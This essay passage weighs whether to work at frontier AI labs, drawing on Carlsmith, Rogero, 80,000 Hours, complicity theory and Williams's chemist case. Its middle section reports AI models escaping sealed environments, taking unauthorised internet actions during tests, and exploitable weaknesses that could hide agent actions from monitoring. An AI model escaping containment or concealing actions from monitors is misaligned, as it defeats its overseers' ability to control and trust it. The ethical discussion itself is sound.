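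One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and accused Carlsmith of straining to defend a decision he knew was wrong. Another reader replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and replies differently. The critic's more useful complaint was that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the company, for instance by lobbying for a treaty to restrain every lab. Carlsmith had written that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. His public case therefore gives good support for the claim that his job may reduce the risk, but much less for the claim that it was his best option.

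### Joe Rogero's case for staying out

Software engineers often ask Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, and he always tells them no. He argues that the labs' main product is research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. Until someone has a reliable solution, he believes, bringing such AI closer also brings extinction closer, so he counts helping with that research among the worst mistakes a person can make.

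He extends the advice to people who would do only safety work, even though he doesn't expect managers to force them onto capabilities teams. He objects that most of the labs' safety work either helps them keep scaling up their models or gives them an excuse to, while the hard problems go unsolved. He credits the labs with some landmark research, including much of the world's work on interpretability. But they spend far more on making AI powerful, and he doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds by much.

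Rogero also answers the other reasons people give for joining:

- **Sounding the alarm.** Labs will probably keep the most alarming information for senior staff. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, so may wait too long for the right moment, and evidence that seems obvious inside a company may not persuade anyone outside it.
- **Changing the company.** A newcomer would have to win influence, avoid absorbing the company's outlook, and then push against its financial interests. Many of the people who tried this at OpenAI have left.
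- **Gaining experience.** The labs' hiring standards are so high that anyone who meets them can already do good research elsewhere.
- **Keeping out someone less careful.** This assumes that nothing better is available. Rogero thinks work on policy is better, because many policymakers are privately worried, the American public largely supports regulation, and a crisis could change what is possible very quickly.

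Coxon's case complicates what Rogero says about alarms. He was a newcomer at Anthropic and revealed no secret, yet his resignation post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. An insider's warning can evidently reach many people without damning evidence. But Coxon had earned that hearing through three years of capabilities work, and Rogero thinks nobody should do that kind of work to be heard.

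Rogero is most persuasive when he points people with machine learning skills to alternatives outside the labs, such as METR. The researcher who listed reasons for and against joining a safety team gives this advice some support, writing that most of the promising research programmes in AI safety began outside the frontier labs, which adopted them later. AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their makers, came from the independent group Redwood Research. But a method only protects people once someone builds it into a real system, and a lab employee is better placed to make sure that happens.

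Rogero's argument is weaker where it moves from the company's overall effect to one person's. Spending most of its money on capabilities shows a lab's overall direction, but Carlsmith has already allowed for a company that does harm. Rogero's advice holds for safety staff only if their work does more to enable or excuse scaling than to make the resulting systems safer, or if they have better options. He may be right about either, but he doesn't estimate how the two effects of safety work compare, and the invented example shows how much depends on that comparison.

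In May 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Your Biggest Lever*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd suggested that much of the disagreement comes down to how likely people think disaster is. Those who expect it, and think alignment research has little hope, see an indefinite pause as the only option. Those who think humanity will probably get through want to improve the odds and are keener on lab jobs. Estimates of the danger can't be the whole explanation, because Carlsmith's is very high and he took the job anyway. The formula depends on how much a person's work would change the risk, and someone who puts the risk at 60% could still think that good research would lower it. Todd's point about whether alignment research has much hope therefore matters more than his point about the likelihood of disaster. If safety research at the labs can't work, the 5 millionths in the example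 become zero and only the harms are left.

### What 80,000 Hours advises for each kind of role

Advice from the charity 80,000 Hours falls between Carlsmith's and Rogero's. The charity thinks well of jobs in technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, designing company rules for releasing models safely, and information security. Because these jobs aim directly at the main sources of danger, it believes a person doing one can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall.

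The charity advises people to avoid most other jobs unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". These jobs include research and engineering meant to produce more powerful models. They also include sales, marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations, because anything that makes the company more successful is likely to speed up its work. The charity thinks that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, probably does the most to hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. Fine-tuning finished models and building applications with them probably does less, though good products bring in investment that pays for more scaling.

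The employer also matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful regardless of how responsible the company is, but that the value of a communications job depends heavily on the company.

Its general rule is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on a very large scale, but it allows for exceptions. If computing power keeps growing while research slows, a later breakthrough could run on far more hardware, which could make progress abrupt and more dangerous. An unusually responsible company might also do good by staying ahead of careless ones. Neither exception helps a job applicant much, because the first is speculative and most labs would say they are the responsible company.

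80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice. In the original 2023 version, it said that many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could even be beneficial. It now says that the vast majority of lab jobs mainly make the company more successful and bring transformative AI closer. 80,000 Hours is not entirely disinterested. It discloses that the co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who holds shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But its advice doesn't seem to favour those companies, since it warns people off most of their jobs.

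The charity says people who do join should keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to resign. It also advises them to watch for changes to their role, because it has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other work. On the podcast, Todd said people should be suspicious when they conclude that the most useful thing they could do is work for a famous, fast-growing, well-paying company, and that they should have a concrete plan for what they would do there. In his experience, most people who disagree with their employer's mission stay only a couple of years. Still, he found it frightening to imagine top labs with no worried people in them.

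### Whether Anthropic has made the race safer

A company's overall effects matter to anyone whose job mainly multiplies what the company does. Amodei argues that Anthropic starts a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are possible, after which competition makes other companies adopt them. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and within about a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable policies. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's example seems to have influenced them.

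Amodei also says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked this but noted that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite whatever it is proud of. His larger objection is that Anthropic races to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and rivals copy the racing as well as the safety. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate and believes a company could set a good example from second place.

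The record on commitments is mixed too. Carlsmith noted that Anthropic had made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier of capability, but that some early investors seem to have understood this as a lasting commitment, which the company's later behaviour would contradict. He also mentioned complaints that Anthropic had quietly weakened its scaling policy, for instance by narrowing a security requirement so that it no longer covered employees with access to the model's weights. He hadn't looked into these complaints in detail and thought the changes might have been reasonable, but he took them as a reason not to rely on voluntary policies as competition grew fiercer. Three months later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. This damages the case for a race to the top more than an ordinary broken promise would, because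 competitors who copied the strict version of a policy can copy the loose one too.

The companies' actions later in the year are better evidence than their earlier promises, because stopping costs money. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sealed environment. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September Anthropic had temporarily halted some of its training because its agents had taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests. OpenAI paused again that month when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

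That second pause at OpenAI lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found ways to escape that the company had not known about. OpenAI blocked them and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that their review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this.

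On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an accident. The company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve the model's alignment and guard its weights better. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time, and that Amodei promised a longer delay if security progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from new shareholders less than two weeks before the announcement.

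These pauses count against Rogero's claim that no major lab can notice that its efforts are failing and stop, since both companies did stop. But he wanted them to stop until they understood their systems better, and the repairs OpenAI described were mostly to the containment around its models. Each company also decided for itself when to start again. The pauses also don't show that having a safety-minded company in the race made the difference. OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had distrusted, paused first, after an accident that would have alarmed almost any management. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence for Amodei's strategy, since no accident forced it. But Amodei himself wrote that only legislation could ensure that every company complies.

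The delay also matters to people deciding whether to work at Anthropic. UA.News reports that the company had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Someone who joined a capabilities team in the autumn may therefore be doing safety work by the new year. A safety researcher who applies now will be easier to replace than before, because the company has found so many substitutes among its own staff.

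## Complicity in what the company does

A job can lower the risk of catastrophe and still be wrong, if it makes someone a party to a wrong against other people. Coxon's feeling that even safety work at Anthropic was complicit needs an argument behind it, which would run like this:

1. The company wrongs people by imposing on them a risk of death that they have not accepted.
2. Its employees knowingly contribute to that wrong.
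3. Knowingly contributing to a serious wrong is itself wrong, unless the contributor has a special justification.

So employees without such a justification act wrongly. None of the premises depends on how much difference one person makes, so the argument could count against a job whose net effect looks good. It also seems to apply to every employee. Useful test cases are a pretraining researcher, a safety researcher who studies how models deceive people, and a canteen cook who makes lunch for both.

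### A risk of death that people have not accepted

Few people think driving wrongs anyone, even though drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them. The risk to each pedestrian is tiny, most people benefit from roads, and the law limits how drivers behave. Building superintelligence looks very different if Hubinger is even roughly right. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and the companies largely set their own limits.

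Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI development. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026), she told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the chance of disaster was probably 50% to 60%, but that she didn't really think in those terms. She finds it intolerable that people are living under the risk now, even if disaster never comes.

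One reply is that the people at risk also stand to gain, since advanced AI might cure diseases or even ageing, which will otherwise kill most people now alive. But a surgeon who expects an operation to help still needs the patient's permission. A better reply is that nobody can ask eight billion people, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would also forbid power stations. The usual substitute is permission from governments that answer to those people. Governments let the labs operate, but a legislature that has passed no law about a danger has hardly accepted it on the voters' behalf. Elmore says 60% to 80% of the public supports her group's demands, depending on the demand. Her figures are an advocate's summary of polls, not a vote, but they don't suggest that people have agreed to the risk.

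The premise is therefore strong for anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate and fails for someone who thinks the danger is close to zero. Anthropic can answer that worse companies would impose a greater risk if it stopped. If that is true, it may justify what the company does, but it doesn't mean the public has consented by staying silent.

### How much each employee contributes

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote a book on complicity that grew out of humanitarian work. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), their summary of the book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons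 a wrong that is already over, are not complicit, though they may deserve criticism for other reasons.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online explanation of the book, gives examples from technology. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it. Consultants who install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals, because they carry out part of the plan. The pretraining researcher resembles the consultants. If building a dangerous model is wrong, "complicity" is too mild a word for what he does, because he is building it. The safety researcher is closer to the facial recognition researcher, unless the company could not release the model without her work.

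For contributors, Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on four factors, which the same explanation puts into a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is how bad the wrong is, C is how much the person contributes to it, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. R is her responsibility, which requires that she acts voluntarily and knows both that she is contributing and that the thing is wrong. If R is zero, so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless because she is coerced, an excuse that a machine learning engineer with several job offers doesn't have.

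Ignorance is a limited defence, because R also includes what a person could and should have known. According to a reader's notes on Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), this covers whatever she should have spent time and effort finding out. A researcher who has heard the arguments about extinction for years has less excuse than the cook, who may know only what was on the news.

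Much of C comes from what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. According to the same notes, centrality is the share of the possible ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is essential. Suppose a company could arrive at a dangerous model by many routes, and the routes that need one researcher's technique account for 20% of the total probability. His centrality is then 0.2, while the cook's is zero because no route depends on her.

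The formula does not multiply S (shared purpose) by C (contribution), so someone who shares the company's purpose bears some blame however little they contribute. A pretraining researcher who wants Anthropic to reach superintelligence first shares its purpose, while a safety researcher who joined hoping to slow the race mostly does not. By this measure, a cook who supports the company's purpose could be more to blame than a reluctant safety researcher.

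The formula also has trouble with catastrophes, because when B is enormous, even a tiny contribution produces a lot of blame. If B is 800 million expected deaths and the cook contributes one part in a billion, her lunches account for 0.8 of a death. Lepora and Goodin hold that an act that could never affect the wrong is not complicit in it, so they can avoid this result if her contribution is exactly zero. It plausibly is, since the staff would buy lunch elsewhere without her. But the pretraining researcher can make a similar argument, because the company would hire someone else.

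### Taking part in a collective wrong

The philosopher Christopher Kutz would not accept that excuse. His *Complicitous Accountability* (2000) discusses the firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War, a raid so large that a single airman could truthfully say he had no effect on the number of deaths. Kutz holds every participant accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in the raid.

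A participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together, ties each member to the result. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains this with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese, each because they intend to have a picnic together. Kutz concludes that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the others do, whatever difference she makes to it.

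A case in Bazargan-Forward (2017), *Complicity*, makes it hard to deny that people can be complicit in a harm that would have happened without them. A villain asks criminals for donations to hire a hitman and receives far more than the hitman charges. No single donation was necessary, yet every donor seems to share in the murder. An engineer who says the lab would have hired somebody else is making an excuse the donors could also make.

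Kutz's view clearly counts against the pretraining researcher, who means to help build the model. The safety researcher is harder to place. Kutz imagines Miriam, who leans towards pacifism but works in a university lab on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab, and Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project. Some safety work is like Miriam's. If Anthropic means to have each generation of AI align the next, as Marks described, then someone who trains models to do alignment research carries out a step in the plan for building superintelligence. But someone who tests a model to find out whether the company ought to stop has a purpose that makes sense without the race, and could run the same tests at METR.

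The cook is a harder case for Kutz. He also discusses an engineer whose control modules probably end up in land mines. He considers the engineer complicit because he deals constantly with the company, even if he doubts its aims. The cook also deals with her employer every day, so the same reasoning seems to apply to her. Kutz can soften the verdict because he thinks everyone who takes part is accountable in some form, but the form depends on their position. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* says that no one should accuse the airmen of homicide, but that an airman who didn't care what had happened, because he had made no difference, would be morally defective. The cook may owe only some thought about whom she works for.

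Lawyers disagree about the state of mind that makes someone an accomplice. Bazargan-Forward reports that some follow a 1938 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand and require that she wants the crime to succeed, while others think it is enough that she knows she is helping. A safety researcher who hopes that governments will halt the race would be an accomplice only on the second view. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, takes the harsher side, arguing that people are to blame for collective harms in which they knowingly participate, even if they contribute nothing causally. The complicity argument is also about knowing participation, so it applies to nearly everyone at a frontier lab, and they can avoid blame only if their participation is justified.

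Pauer-Studer distrusts tests of intention because people describe their own intentions favourably. She asks whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the organisation they work for. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. He took considerable personal risks, and after the war he compared himself to the Americans investigating war crimes. Pauer-Studer argues that he was still complicit. A judge under the rule of law has to aim at justice, which the SS made impossible, so his description of himself was incoherent.

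The same form of argument can be applied to safety staff, although a frontier lab is nothing like the SS. A safety researcher says that she is making AI safe. If the race makes that impossible, as Coxon comes close to saying, then she has misdescribed her job, however sincere she is. If the race only makes success unlikely, her description can still be accurate. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is not clearly on track is much weaker than a claim that success is impossible, and the labs' pauses in training suggest that worries about safety can still change what the labs do. Pauer-Studer also rejects the rule that anyone with a professional role in a guilty organisation is complicit in what it does, because some people stay and try to subvert it.

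Her test is oddly easy for the pretraining researcher to pass, because he can coherently say that his job is to build powerful AI. So coherence can't be all that matters, and it works best as an extra requirement for people who claim to be doing good from inside a lab.

### When helping is permissible

Catholic moral theology has rules for people whose work assists someone else's wrongdoing. Barrera (2011), in *The nature of material cooperation and moral complicity*, credits them to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian. Someone who shares the wrongdoer's wrongful intention cooperates formally, which is always a sin. Someone who assists with the action without sharing the intention cooperates materially. Material cooperation is permissible if what she does is good or neutral in itself and she has a just reason for it. The graver the wrong and the more closely she assists, the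 stronger that reason must be.

No lab wants to kill people, so if a lab has a bad will, it lies in the decision to build the technology while accepting the danger to everyone else. A pretraining researcher who endorses that decision cooperates formally, and because he also carries out part of it, he is a co-principal in Barrera's terms. One who disagrees with the decision but stays for the money cooperates materially, but so closely that a salary is a weak reason to stay. Given what is at stake, a safety researcher also needs a very strong reason, but hers is at least the right kind, because she is trying to reduce the harm that makes the company's conduct wrong. Whether it is strong enough depends on how likely her work is to succeed.

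The company's cook is not to blame for what the company does. Help that is indirect or inessential needs only a proportionate reason, and earning a living by making lunch is surely one. The Jesuit Post (2012) gives the example of an IT worker who repairs a student's internet connection so he can do schoolwork, which the student then uses to look at pornography.

Lepora and Goodin also conclude that complicity is sometimes the best course in a bad situation. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, recounts the incident that prompted their book. After a medical session in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her answer made her complicit in what he might do. The review also mentions Oskar Schindler, who contributed to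 the Nazi war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews. Lepora and Goodin still want people to recognise early that their involvement needs justifying, and to admit that the lesser evil is still an evil, whatever their intentions.

A safety researcher who thinks she can't stop the race but can make it less deadly is in a position somewhat like Lepora's. But unlike Lepora, who did not work for the soldier's army, the researcher works for the company, so she has to justify what she contributes to it as well as what she prevents.

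### Safety-washing

The Jesuit Post also says that indirect help must carry no danger of scandal, which in Catholic usage means leading other people into wrongdoing by one's example. Safety staff run this danger more than anyone else at a lab, because their presence reassures people in a way that another pretraining researcher's does not. Companies can safety-wash with inflated benchmark scores, but the easiest way for them to look more careful than they are is to employ real safety researchers, especially admired ones.

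The company benefits most clearly in recruitment. Anthropic's reputation for safety drew Coxon, who then worked on capabilities. Mikhail Samin claims in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The number is his impression, but if he is even partly right, the safety staff help attract the people who build the models.

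Habryka argued that a lab can advertise a job as safety work and then have the new employee set up RLHF or reduce bias, which may help safety a little but mainly makes money. He was writing in a discussion that began with Eevee (2023), *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*. He judges people who do capabilities work more harshly if they call it safety.

Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith's arrival probably made many Anthropic employees feel better about working there, since someone they admired had made the same choice. She is guessing at how other people feel, but if she is right, Carlsmith's published reservations would do little to prevent this effect, because colleagues who read them would see that a thoughtful person can share their doubts and still take the job.

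The claim that safety staff help the company get lighter regulation is more doubtful. A legislator who sees respected researchers at a lab might conclude that the lab can regulate itself. But many of those researchers are asking governments to act, as the signatories of July's open letter did, so their presence may well lead to stricter regulation.

Safety staff can also use their position to alarm people. Samin tells his readers not to work at Anthropic, but he grants that some people there do very useful work, mostly by showing that alignment is hard. Outsiders had said for years that the labs had no plan for superintelligence, but the claim carried more weight when Hubinger made it about his own employer. Safety-washing depends on a company looking more careful than it is, and a researcher who describes the danger candidly makes that gap smaller.

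Candour can also help the company, which may look more trustworthy for publishing alarming results about its models. Shapira would set a stricter condition. He said that if he worked at Anthropic, he would at least want to state on his public profile that somebody should stop the company. He suggested that recruits could demand such terms together, rather like a union. Elmore doubted that agreements with Anthropic were worth much, and alleged that it makes staff sign non-disparagement agreements like those that caused anger at OpenAI. Whatever their contracts contain, Hubinger and Marks spoke out in September. A researcher who says nothing while the company advertises her work has the hardest time answering the charge of safety-washing.

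### Whether to blame the people who take the jobs

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore called him a "sellout". She complained to Shapira that Carlsmith's essay gave every reason against joining, that he then joined anyway, and that people congratulated him for it. She guessed that he went because the work was too exciting to miss and nobody was going to punish him. She is right that admitting an objection doesn't answer it. But Carlsmith did argue that the reasons for going were stronger, and Elmore offers little evidence about his motives beyond the choice itself.

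In March 2023, Eevee asked effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, to show restraint in criticizing people for the jobs they take, and later clarified that the request was about safety staff at the labs. Eevee argued that outsiders seldom know why someone took a job, and that people resent unsolicited criticism. Eevee also argued that since nobody knows which approach to safety will work, it would be better not to divide the people working on it.

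Most of the replies disagreed. Habryka thought a person's career accounts for most of her effect on the world, so it should affect her standing among people who care about such effects. A user called Larks said nobody waits for an invitation before telling a friend not to drive drunk. Another, called levin, brought up FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in a fraud a few months earlier, and argued that a habit of not judging colleagues' work leads people to trust institutions that don't deserve it. But levin also wanted critics to speak politely and listen to the answers, and Larks thought worried people who joined the labs might well be doing good. The plea is sound as advice on how to criticise but not as a rule against criticism, because a researcher who never hears the case against her job can't respond to it.

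The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants AI lab employees to be treated much more harshly. In a 2025 LessWrong thread, he argued that people who say AI threatens everyone's children, but won't condemn those who build it, will convince nobody. He called for stigma and ostracism, including for safety staff, whose work he regards as public relations. He thought those who left and blew the whistle should have a path to redemption. Another commenter agreed that the work was evil but objected to calling the workers evil, because doing so ends conversations that might change their minds. Miller answered that a decade of friendly conversation had not slowed the companies down. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller hoped to shame, wrote that the thread's comparisons with Nazis only made its participants less appealing to talk to.

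Someone who does capabilities work at Anthropic also replied to Miller. The thread gives only his first name, Drake, but the description fits Drake Thomas, who, according to his forum profile, was on Anthropic's pretraining team in October 2024. He wrote that lab employees range from people of unremarkable character, who tell themselves a vague story about doing good, to deeply principled people. In his view, they usually break no moral rule by taking the job, because they don't believe it does the harm that critics see in it. He thought his own work reduced existential risk on balance, but gave about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful.

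Miller called this special pleading. He wrote that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill 8 billion, and that most people in the AI industry have heard the arguments. Another commenter objected that a mistaken belief is not always an excuse. Someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam bears some responsibility for cleaning up the mess, and a manufacturer can be legally liable for a harmful product even after following every safety procedure. The Anthropic employee then conceded that negligence or wilful ignorance could be a fair and serious charge against many people at the labs.

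The manufacturer may owe compensation without deserving blame, and nobody could clean up after an extinction. Negligence is the better charge, because some lab staff seem not to have looked into what they could and should have known. In the discussion of Eevee's post, one user recalled meeting an Anthropic developer who worked on capabilities, put the chance of doom at 50%, and seemed to have given safety little thought.

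The employee who answered Miller had thought about it a good deal, so that charge doesn't apply to him. But he also can't plead ignorance of the danger, because he had estimated its probability. His defence has to be that his reasons for thinking his work would help were strong enough to justify a one-in-four chance of doing immense harm to people who had never accepted the risk.

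## If I refuse, someone worse will do it

Many lab employees would answer that the public faces this risk whoever takes the job, and is safer if a worried person takes it than if a reckless one does. Philosophers have debated that excuse for half a century through the case of George, a chemist Bernard Williams invented in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In that book, J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and Williams attacks it.

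George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster. He wants George partly because the other man's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

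For a utilitarian, the choice is easy. George should take the job because his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams thinks that answer is wrong, and also objects to how little the utilitarian has to consider to reach it.

### What Williams means by integrity

Williams says that utilitarians are committed to a strong doctrine of negative responsibility. They hold George responsible for a worse outcome if he knows that refusing will lead to it, even though another man would bring it about. Williams tests this doctrine with a second case, in which Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty, but Williams argues that Jim will not have made him do it. The soldier has his own intentions, so it is misleading to treat the killings as something Jim does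 through him. Williams still thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, so he isn't claiming that people must always refuse to do harm themselves.

George's case differs because of what Williams calls commitments, the projects and attitudes around which a person builds his life. Williams gives opposition to chemical and biological warfare as an example. A utilitarian counts the satisfaction George would get from sticking to his commitment, finds that other interests outweigh it, and tells him to set the commitment aside. Williams finds this absurd, because the sum comes out that way only because of another man's ambitions. For Williams, people have integrity when they act from their deepest convictions. Someone who drops those convictions whenever the sums change is letting other people's projects determine what he does.

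That is why Williams thinks the utilitarian misdescribes George's situation. George's reluctance expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, but the utilitarian treats it as an unpleasant feeling, which can't weigh much against people's lives. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that his judgement is mistaken, because it assumes that the reluctance is only a feeling.

But people can also be deeply committed to bad things. A researcher who has dreamed since childhood of building a superintelligence would betray himself by resigning, just as George would by accepting. George's integrity explains why the choice matters so much to him, but he also has to be right about the weapons to have a good case for refusing. Williams himself says that these considerations don't solve practical dilemmas on their own.

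### Side effects and clean hands

Some utilitarians would try to justify George's refusal on utilitarian grounds, for instance by counting the influence of his example. Williams distrusts this argument. He observes that if an act does good, copying it does harm only when people wrongly think their situation is the same. He also thinks George is too obscure to have imitators. The effect is more plausible at a frontier lab. A young engineer might see an admired philosopher join to work on safety and conclude that it is fine to join the pretraining team. That engineer would be mistaking his situation for the philosopher's, and the philosopher ought to count this against joining.

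Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains the utilitarian answer that the philosopher Jonathan Glover defended in a 1975 paper. He thought that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people believe their acts make no difference when they do. He imagined 100 bandits robbing a village where 100 people are about to eat 100 beans each. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager could notice one bandit's theft, but they all go hungry, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, an engineer who brings superintelligence forward by an hour can't claim to make no difference if thousands of colleagues are doing the same. Glover also feared that if people generally accepted the "no difference" excuse, they would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. He raised the possibility of keeping it secret among a few people,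 but it is already widely known in the AI industry.

The harshest reply to George is that he keeps his own conscience clean while other people suffer for it. If the keen chemist builds deadlier weapons, George's scruples won't help their victims. Glover called this a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. In the later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams concludes that people are morally self-indulgent when they care more about their own goodness than about the things good people care about. Going against the utilitarian sum can't be enough to make George self-indulgent, or the charge would merely repeat that he disagrees with utilitarians. A man who does something reckless for Isolde is self-indulgent if he does it because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan, but not if he does it out of love for her.

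Utilitarians can have this fault too. Williams describes a man who abandons a dependent for the general welfare because he is attached to his image as a virtuous utilitarian. George may well say "not through me", but Williams argues that we can't tell his motive from these words. He could be afraid of contamination, or proud, or horrified by what the weapons do. Integrity isn't a motive either, because a person who acts with integrity is thinking about the cause and not about himself.

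This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but George could refuse for an admirable reason and still be wrong. If he refuses because the weapons horrify him, he has to face the fact that the other chemist will probably produce more of them. Williams's test is also useful to lab employees, who can fail it whether they leave or stay. Someone who resigns in order to feel clean is self-indulgent, and so is someone who stays because she enjoys being the only responsible person there. Williams warns that motives are hard to know, including one's own. He gives some weight to whether the person suffers for the choice, as George does, though his wife and children suffer too.

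### George in a frontier lab

George would do good in the weapons job only by doing it less well than his rival. The same excuse works for a capabilities researcher only if he is slower or more careful than whoever would replace him. Deliberately working slowly is difficult at a company that measures results, and it cheats an employer who is paying for effort. It may also achieve little, because a frontier lab has many other engineers and its competitors won't slow down with it. He could argue for caution instead, but then his excuse depends on whether people listen to him.

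Suppose instead that the older chemist had asked George to make the weapons safer. If he designed better seals to keep germs inside the building, he would protect the neighbours without making the weapons easier to use. If he developed a vaccine for the army's own soldiers, he would also save lives, but remove one of the generals' reasons not to attack. Safety researchers at AI labs face the same problem when their fixes make a model fit to sell.

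But a safety job is easier to defend at a frontier AI lab than at a weapons laboratory like George's. A chemical weapon kills people when it works as its makers intend, so safety work in George's laboratory would not reduce the main harm. Hubinger and Marks mostly fear an AI system that does *not* do what its makers intend, and a safety researcher who prevents that prevents the harm that made the company's work so objectionable. Misuse is a partial exception, since a perfectly obedient AI could still serve a tyrant.

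The objection from integrity also depends on a person's commitments. A safety job may express a deep commitment to preventing extinction, but it would go against a commitment to the view that nobody should be running this race, which seems to be Coxon's. On Williams's view, two people could agree about every fact and each be right to choose differently. That would vindicate both Coxon and Hubinger, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether the job itself is acceptable.

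### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

In February 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. He believed that scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction, so he tried to put the idea out of his mind. But he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples, and that August he asked his professor in Poland whether to work on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, the professor left the decision to Rotblat's conscience but said he wouldn't do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat started experiments in Liverpool. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he wanted a bomb only so that nobody would use one, since Hitler might hold back if the other side could retaliate.

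Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, at Los Alamos in January 1944. He soon saw that his fear of Germany getting the bomb first was probably groundless, since the Americans were still far from success despite spending enormous resources, and Germany was losing the war. But he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut, so he stayed, unhappily. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat remembers feeling betrayal on their behalf.

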